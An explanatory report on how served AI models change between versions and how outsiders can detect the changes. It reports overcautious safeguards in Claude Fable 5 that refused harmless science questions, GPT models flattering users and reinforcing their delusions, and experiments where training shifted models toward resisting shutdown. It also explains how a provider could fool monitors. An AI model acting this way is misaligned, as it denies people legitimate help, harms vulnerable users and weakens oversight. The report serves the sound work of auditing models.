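By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff" and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with users notified every time, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Users could report suspected classifier mistakes from Claude Code or the apps, or submit an appeal form for API requests.

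The restriction itself still blocks the same kind of work, so Howard's complaint about Anthropic's lead still applies. Willison wrote that dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing course quickly but said this did not fully restore trust. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved. He praised the company for reversing the policy without first trying to defend it, but wanted a fuller account of how the mistake had happened.

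There was little time to see how the visible version worked, because access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic warned that visibility would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. In its launch post, it admitted that it had deliberately made the existing ones cautious and that they sometimes caught harmless requests. It reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

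Users were still complaining about refusals of harmless science questions when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 falls back to another model less often on cybersecurity questions and never on biology or chemistry questions. Anthropic could leave out the fallback for biology and chemistry because it considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in those fields.

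## How much does behaviour change between versions, and do earlier tests still hold?

Researchers can measure changes in a served model by asking it the same questions at different times. In the best-known attempt, from 2023, GPT-4 appeared to lose its ability to identify prime numbers within three months. Many people misread that result, and later comparisons can be misread in the same way.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

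*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The paper's first edition covered four tasks: recognising primes, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. For the first task, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's March version was right 97.6% of the time and its June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

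OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, and the researchers chose them for that reason. The paper is therefore evidence of how much two versions can differ, but not of a model changing silently under the same name.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that OpenAI had changed the model's default guess, and that neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

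Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. The table compares GPT-4's scores with those of three simple rules.

| Who answers | 500 primes only | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| A model that always says "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| A model that always says "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Someone who looks only at the last digit | 100% | about 84% |
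| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% |

The balanced test supports the objection for the June version, which called almost 99% of the thousand numbers composite and so scored about as well as random guessing.

The March version's 84% may reflect a shortcut rather than real skill. About 67% of the composites in the tested range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who calls those numbers composite and all others prime gets every prime right and 67% of the composites, which averages out at about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March version's answers and judged the logic mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the model listed the right divisors without trying any of them.

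The revised paper establishes that the June version did worse with the same prompt, and attributes this to the model not following the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers left the instruction out, the gap between the versions narrowed from 33 percentage points to less than 9.

A second maths task is better evidence, because a habit of answering yes or no can't raise the score. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. (13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1.) With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The March version scored only 27.0% without those instructions, so writing out its reasoning had made it much more accurate. The June version no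 longer produced that reasoning when asked.

It is still unclear whether the June version could have solved these problems with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, which it gets mostly from its first, expensive training run, and its behaviour, which cheaper later training (post-training) can change at any time. In a talk that October, they said there was no evidence that the model had lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were now needed to bring it out. That was a reasonable reading in 2023, but the distinction between capability and behaviour is less clear now that providers also use post-training to improve maths and coding, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in early 2025.

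### Change, decline and the impression of decline

A model has changed if its answers to the same questions differ by more than chance, but whether it has got worse depends on what the user needs. By June 2023, GPT-4 had begun to add explanatory text around the code it wrote. This probably helped people reading the answers in a chat window, but it caused errors in programs that ran the output directly. Chen and colleagues counted the added text as an error. In the first version of their paper, they did not check whether the code itself was correct.

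The other results were just as mixed. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but better at questions that require several pieces of information. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the balanced prime test.

Before the paper came out, many enthusiasts already believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took the paper's results on prime numbers as proof. One of the researchers, Matei Zaharia, confirmed that the team was not suggesting this. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for why the model seems to decline, that people notice more of its limitations the longer they use it. They add that people work out prompts that suit one version, and an update then breaks them. These users are worse off even if the model is as capable as before.

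Some users expect a new model to get worse before it has had time to change. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, quotes a user who responded to the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 by advising others to "save everything you can so you have proof when they quietly make it worse". About three weeks later, a fault on Anthropic's servers degraded Opus 4.1 for roughly three days. The user had correctly predicted a decline, but without evidence, and Anthropic had not planned it.

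An unchanged model can also answer the same question differently, so someone who repeats only a few questions could easily conclude that the provider has replaced it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent models identical questions about moral dilemmas days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average position moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1 because its answers flipped in both directions and the changes cancelled out.

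### What happens over weeks and months

Comparing a model's behaviour on two dates can't show whether it changed gradually or overnight. Several teams have therefore tested API models at short intervals, mostly with questions about politics.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They produced these by varying each of 573 questions in 22 ways, for instance by adding "I am a Democrat". Answers to some questions about the campaign could change with the news, but answers to others should have stayed the same, so a shift in those pointed to a change in the model or the system around it. The team found both gradual drifts and sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation.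 The changes were often mild, but they persisted across questions.

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with 200 political questions a week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged over time. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compared 4,000 answers from four separately named models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and found a similar trend, with the newer models appearing less left-leaning.

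A new version can refuse some users more often and others less often. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July on questions about abortion. When the simulated user was moderately liberal, the share of replies that answered the question fell from 29% to 15%. When the user was undecided, it rose from zero to 7%. An average over all users would have hidden much of this difference.

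*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the most detailed study of consumer apps. Twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. He made each request in a new chat. The two requests each day were identical, so the difference between their answers measured the model's ordinary randomness.

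Three services changed during the month:

| Service | When | What a user could see | What changed in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Nothing, unless they asked for the model's knowledge cutoff | Comments 16% longer; average reform score 3.41 instead of 3.67 |
| Mistral's chatbot | From 27 September | A renamed option and, a day later, a missing one | Average size of action scores down from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence down from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
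| Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | Scores of zero up from 2.5% to 14.3% |

Mistral's case is the clearest. Mistral had announced in its release notes that it would move accounts to a new interface in phases, but it didn't document which model would answer there. The new system's confidence scores were lower on every day than the old system's had been on any day.

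The evidence on Sonnet 5 is less direct, because a model's report of its own knowledge cutoff is unreliable. But on the one day in the middle of the episode when the model gave its usual cutoff, its comments also returned to their usual length. Vasilyev chose which Opus days to count as unusual after seeing the data, which makes differences easier to find. He therefore compared all days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all days from then on, and most of the differences were still larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the cause of either episode.

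Except at Mistral, these shifts were smaller than the differences between companies. On the action scale, two answers from the same Claude or Gemini model on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. Answers 25 days apart differed by about 0.5 to 0.6 points, partly because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day. For Mistral, the 25-day difference was about 1.0, mostly because of the new system. Answers from different companies' chatbots differed by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points, but even then, two chatbots disagreed about whether an action had been good or bad in only about 4% of cases. A user who wanted a rough verdict could therefore usually rely on an old answer, but a researcher comparing averages could think a chatbot's opinion had changed when the company had replaced the system behind it.

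The three projects that repeated their questions daily or weekly lasted between 30 days and 36 weeks. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that such measurement should be permanent, so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics.

The largest reversal was in responses to users with mental health problems. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories and recorded how the tested model responded over 20 turns. Graders marked harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, the model served as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour across 14 scenarios. By early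 October, the model served under the same name showed more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a similar factor.

The name was an alias, so OpenAI had not promised to keep the model fixed. The August figures come from an earlier run of SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and small differences in set-up may have contributed to the change. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, so a fault in the test is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. By October the behaviour had improved, and anyone still relying on the August result would have been warning people about a problem that had mostly disappeared from that endpoint.

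### Does a safety test of one checkpoint cover the next?

Safety results can go out of date just as quickly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and covered three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro: the previews of 25 March and 6 May 2025 and the finished model of June. In categories such as physical violence, the finished model made about 50 percentage points fewer attempts than the previews. A customer who rejected Gemini because of its spring results would have had good reason to test it again in August.

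Later models are not always safer. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often models discouraged self-harm in conversations marked by delusions. The rate was 16.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, 30.0% for GPT-4o, 20.3% for the later GPT-4.1 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4. These are separately named models, but if behaviour can get worse between a company's named releases, customers have no reason to assume that it only improves when the company updates a model without renaming it.

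An update made for unrelated reasons can still affect a model's safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites experiments in which training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. Kaplan also trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then asked them unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept being shut down or would take more resources than a task needed.

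Qwen3.5-9B, one of two models tested, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful advice grew.

A safety test result at one reasoning effort may therefore not hold at another. Providers change that setting to save time, as Anthropic did in Claude Code and OpenAI did in ChatGPT in early 2026. Kaplan's result gives providers a reason to test at every setting they offer. But he caused the drift deliberately, in models far smaller than theirs, so his result isn't evidence that either company's change made its model less safe.

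Test results can also differ between the API and the app. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offered the API model name they used so that people could test the ChatGPT model. A safety test through the API would therefore have overstated harmful behaviour in the app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more harmful behaviour than the API.

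The same questions arise for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated network to measure how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint under the same name completed it in 6 of 10.

The newer checkpoint may well have been better, but ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish that. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one AISI saw about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Kaplan recommends comparing a model with itself first, to find out how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

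For some decisions the uncertainty hardly matters. The April result had already shown that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, and a defender should prepare for that whether it succeeds three times in ten or six. A result of 0 out of 10 would have been much less reliable, because a model with a true success rate of 20% fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and the next checkpoint might succeed more often. Testers therefore need to recheck a finding that a model can't do something dangerous after each update, although an earlier success usually remains a useful warning.

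### When another model answers part of the test

Claude Fable 5 caused evaluators a different problem in June 2026, because its safeguards blocked some test questions that Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the benchmarking company Vals AI allowed this fallback and published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

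| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond when its score included Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 94th when it didn't. Excluding those answers lowered the score by nearly 38 percentage points, so about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8.

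Which score is more relevant to a developer depends on whether they had switched on the fallback. If they had, their answers would have been as good as the 93.18% score indicates. Under the API's default, they would have received errors on the blocked questions, so 55.56% was closer to their experience. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability in science, because outside users couldn't get its answers to the blocked questions.

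Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, combined the two models' answers in its headline score. Fable 5 came first, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, scored them separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of the switch, because the diverted tasks may have been harder. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

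Anthropic could also adjust the safeguards at any time, which would change a score even if the weights stayed the same. Some tests never took place. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps part of its reasoning test secret, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required all users to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days.

### Repeating an experiment on a model that has moved

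Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result within days because OpenAI still served both snapshots and Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' responses. Few later studies have been as easy to repeat. The models in *It's the Thought that Counts* changed twice while the researchers were designing their test. Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments in autumn 2025 and published the results in April 2026. By then, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, so two of their four set-ups no longer existed.

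Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that safety benchmarks are "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ from the tested one the next day. Their finding that ChatGPT-5 was less harmful than ChatGPT-4o was useful to people choosing between the two that autumn, and GPT-4o's API results stayed much the same for two months. But readers often take such a result as a fact about a model, when it describes a service on certain dates.

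This also makes disagreements hard to settle. Suppose one team finds that a model gives sound advice about a drug interaction, and six months later another team finds that it doesn't. The first team may have made a mistake, the second may have worded the question differently, or the provider may have changed the model in between. With an open-weight model, the second team could download the original weights and repeat the first team's test. With a model served only over an API, it can repeat the test only while the provider keeps the old snapshot available.

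Researchers can limit how much these changes undermine their results. Huang treats the model version, the request settings and the date of the request as part of what he measured. Vasilyev advises anyone analysing his data to treat Mistral's chatbot as two systems, before and after 27 September. He could date the change only because he had asked the same questions every day. One test in early September and another in October would not have shown when it happened.

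Publishing the raw answers helps most. Cen and colleagues released the responses they collected over four months of the election campaign, so others can reanalyse them with better methods. But once a provider withdraws one of those models, nobody can ask it questions the survey left out.

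## How can an outsider detect a change?

An outsider who suspects that a served model has changed can usually examine only its replies. An unchanged model's replies also vary, so comparing one old reply with one new one cannot show whether the model has changed. The outsider needs two batches of replies, collected at different times, and a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether both batches could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same set of probabilities for every possible reply.

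Even a simple test takes many replies. Suppose the shop's model used to accept the kettle return 80% of the time and now accepts it 70% of the time. If the shop tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, it would need about 290 replies from before the change and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, run every hour on a model that never changed, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real changes, unless the monitor pays for more replies. Researchers often summarise a method's accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

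### Repeating a benchmark

The obvious method is to give the model the same test every day and compare its scores, much as the 2023 study of ChatGPT did with two snapshots. But repeated testing can cost too much to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Test scores can also stay almost the same when the model has changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues compared open-weight models with versions quantized to 8 bits per number in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% after quantization. On a set of hard science questions, the quantized version scored slightly higher.

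Asking the model what it is works even worse. The models Cai and colleagues tested could usually name their family or developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or number format less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt could make them identify themselves as a different company's model. The team also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing style. Such classifiers had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but here they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized version.

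### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the replies without marking it right or wrong. The user sends the same prompts many times and collects an old batch and a new one. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then works out the average similarity *k* within the old batch, within the new batch and between the two:

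$$\text{distance}=k_{\text{old, old}}+k_{\text{new, new}}-2\,k_{\text{old, new}}$$

Suppose replies match at an average of 20% of positions within each batch but only 18% across batches. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.04. If the model had not changed, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To judge whether 0.04 is large, the user can run a permutation test. The software pools the replies from both batches, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If nothing has changed, it shouldn't matter which batch a reply came from, so the original distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.04, the test indicates a change.

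In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test caught quantized and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across the different alterations. It also caught a model more than half the time after one short round of fine-tuning. This worked even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an outsider doesn't have to guess which subject an update affected.

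Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Azure and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, and that no provider saw the results before publication.

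The audit established that some hosts were serving something other than Meta's published model, but not that their versions were worse or had changed since launch. On a coding test, the distance between two providers' outputs was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The audit also depended on having Meta's weights. Customers have no reference copy of GPT or Claude, so they can compare either model only with replies they saved earlier. If they start monitoring after a bad update, they will not detect it.

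A test of whole batches can also miss a change that affects only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a model's replies with replies from an 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution no better than chance. This is worrying because real faults often affect only some requests. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected at most 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, though its effects may have been easier to spot than those of quantization.

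Passing the test means only that researchers found no difference on the questions they asked, so it does not prove that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point after using the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini failed on both maths and science questions.

### Tracking log probabilities

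A reply shows which token the software picked but not how close the others came. Some APIs also return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and Chauvin and colleagues built their 2025 method on these. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return and record the logprobs. After repeating this for an old batch and a new one, they calculate

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|$$

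Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen in either batch, and *ā<sub>i</sub>* is the average logprob of token *i*. If a token is missing from one response's list, the software uses the lowest logprob on that list, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose only two tokens ever appear. The first token's average logprob has moved from −0.20 to −0.35, and the second's from −1.90 to −1.40. These are changes of 0.15 and 0.50, so *S* = 0.325. In terms of probability, the first token has fallen from about 82% to 70% and the second has risen from 15% to 25%.

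A permutation test then asks how often shuffled batches give an *S* at least as large:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of shuffles with } S_{\text{shuffled}}\ge S}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

Ten old responses and ten new ones can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways. If the old values for each token do not overlap with the new ones, only two of those splits give an *S* as large as 0.325: the real one and the same split with the groups swapped. Chance alone would therefore very rarely produce such a result (*p* is about 0.00001).

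To measure accuracy, the researchers altered five small open-weight models in 58 ways each, for instance by fine-tuning them for a few steps or deleting some of their weights. They compared three methods:

| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
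| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

The costs are for one round of prompts an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test compared two batches of ten rounds, so at that pace the new batch would take ten hours to collect.

The first and last intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. Model Equality Testing did badly because many of these changes were tiny. It reliably detected deleted weights only when half of the model's weights were deleted, while logprob tracking detected the deletion of one in a thousand. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters (weights), so the figures may not apply exactly to the much larger models that companies sell.

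### What the field study found

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule in their four-month study of 189 real endpoints. For each endpoint, they compared 24 hourly responses with the next 24. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They would not have flagged the example above, with an *S* of 0.325, although a permutation test would have left almost no doubt that something had changed.

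This strictness was sensible, because a looser rule applied to 1.7 million responses could have produced thousands of alarms. It does mean that smaller changes went uncounted. The table breaks down the 37 suspected changes by provider:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
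| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The study found no changes in OpenAI's endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of tracking. At its average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, it would have found about six. A true rate above 0.43, or about one change every 28 months, would have been unlikely to produce none. This calculation treats the endpoints as independent, but they aren't entirely, because one infrastructure change can affect many of them at once.

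The models behind OpenAI's names on its own API, including the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, therefore seem to have been stable in the second half of 2025. That is good news for customers who pin snapshots there, but not a guarantee, because the rule ignored small changes and a one-letter text prompt tests very little. The test might well have missed a fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6 Sol's image understanding in September 2026.

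Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, so an open-weight model's name at a third-party host was a less reliable guide to what was being served than a closed model's name at OpenAI. The host also seems to matter for closed models, since one of Azure's two suspected changes was to GPT-4o, which showed none on OpenAI's own endpoints.

None of this applies to ChatGPT or any other app. The researchers sent a bare "x" to API endpoints, bypassing ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and router. OpenAI could have changed all three every week and the table would still show zero. The tests would also have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update if, as seems likely, it reached only ChatGPT. For the same reason, monitoring Anthropic's API would not have detected the company's three changes to Claude Code.

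### What logprob tracking misses

Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock did not offer them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them either. Customers of several leading models therefore can't use the most sensitive method.

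The field study also had no independent record of when the models really changed, so nobody can say how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the monitor missed. An alarm doesn't reveal its cause either. Chauvin and colleagues argue that any lasting shift matters to users and that providers should disclose it. That makes sense for researchers trying to repeat an experiment, but the shop would want to know whether to retest its returns desk or ignore the alarm.

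Partial faults are also hard to detect this way. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server whose logprobs differed by 2 on average, *S* would rise by only about 0.32. If Claude had returned logprobs, Anthropic's routing fault might still have stayed below the alarm level, even in its worst hour. Because the routing was sticky, a monitor might have reached only healthy servers, or only faulty ones.

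A dishonest provider could recognise the monitor's requests and answer them with the old model while everyone else got the new one. Hourly requests containing only "x" are easy to recognise. The monitor could vary its prompts instead, since longer ones work at least as well and cost only slightly more. A provider caught deceiving a monitor would also look far worse than one that had made an unannounced update. Providers can also obstruct monitoring without meaning to. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there, although its own API still accepted them.

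### A method that needs only tokens

The group's 2026 method, B3IT, works without logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, the model's output on these prompts is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model.

The temperature formula explains why. If the first token's score is ahead of the second's by *d*, and no other token comes close, the software picks the first with probability

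$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens have equal logits and a small update puts the first ahead by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an outsider would need more than 600,000 replies from each side of the update to have a good chance of noticing. At temperature 0.001, its probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a few replies will reveal. If the first token had already been ahead by 1, the software would have picked it every time at this lower temperature, before and after the update, and the outsider would have learned nothing. The paper proves more generally that when there is a tie, sensitivity to almost all small changes grows without limit as the temperature falls towards zero, and that it vanishes when there is no tie.

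Exact ties are common in practice, even though the scores can take so many values that ties should almost never happen. Rounding and changing batch sizes shift the scores slightly. These small variations stop an unchanged model from repeating itself, but they also make this method possible.

To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers vary. On most commercial APIs they tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the model's normal behaviour. For each later check, they send each of these prompts three times.

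In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token appears in one batch and not in the other. If the model hasn't changed, a false alarm can happen only when at least one batch misses one of the tied tokens. With *k* tied tokens, the chance that a batch of *n* replies does so is at most

$$k\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n}$$

If an unchanged model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, the chance that all its replies show the same token is 25% for three new replies and practically zero for 50 old ones. With ten new replies, the chance would be 0.2%. Missed changes are much less of a worry. If an update makes the model always choose one of the two tokens, the test can miss it only if all 50 old replies happened to show that same token.

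Three replies to one prompt are therefore too few for this rule. The researchers instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved and averaged this over the five prompts. On nine small models altered in the same ways as before, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best version of Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints on real services once a day for 23 days. They counted only differences that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matches an entry in Together AI's own changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Two changes to DeepSeek V3 at other hosts may have been similar swaps. Only one of the eight changes is independently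 confirmed, but the logprob study had no confirmed changes.

The method can monitor some closed models that logprob tracking can't. The search found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none for the same model on Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. Two of the failures were reasoning models on Bedrock whose first tokens were hidden reasoning that the researchers couldn't see. Other reasoning models had to produce hundreds of tokens before giving a visible answer, which makes each check more expensive.

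Neither of the group's methods, as published, currently works on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model doesn't accept a custom temperature, so a monitor can't make border inputs sensitive by turning the temperature down. Customers have to use slower, more expensive comparisons of whole replies instead.

Border inputs also have to be found again for each model, because a prompt that produces a tie in one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce one in a different model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this search by sending every endpoint the same fixed set of ordinary prompts. This makes it easier to follow many endpoints through repeated changes, but a fixed set is also easier for a provider to recognise.

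### What a provider could prove

All these methods look for symptoms. A provider willing to cooperate could supply evidence about the model itself.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hosts of open-weight models attach a small proof to each reply. As a model generates text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. For every 32 tokens, the host records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large numbers least. The host then encodes them in the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes to store all the activations for a small Llama model.

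A checker with the same weights then runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model and compares the largest activations, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In tests on three small models, the scheme detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms.

The checker doesn't have to examine every reply. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model on untrusted computers, and notes that checkers can pick batches of replies at random. If they examined 10% of batches, a host that cheated on 50 batches would escape detection only about 0.5% of the time. The project separately checked how the computers had picked their tokens, a step that TOPLOC's proof doesn't cover. The proof therefore would not have revealed Anthropic's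 bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token.

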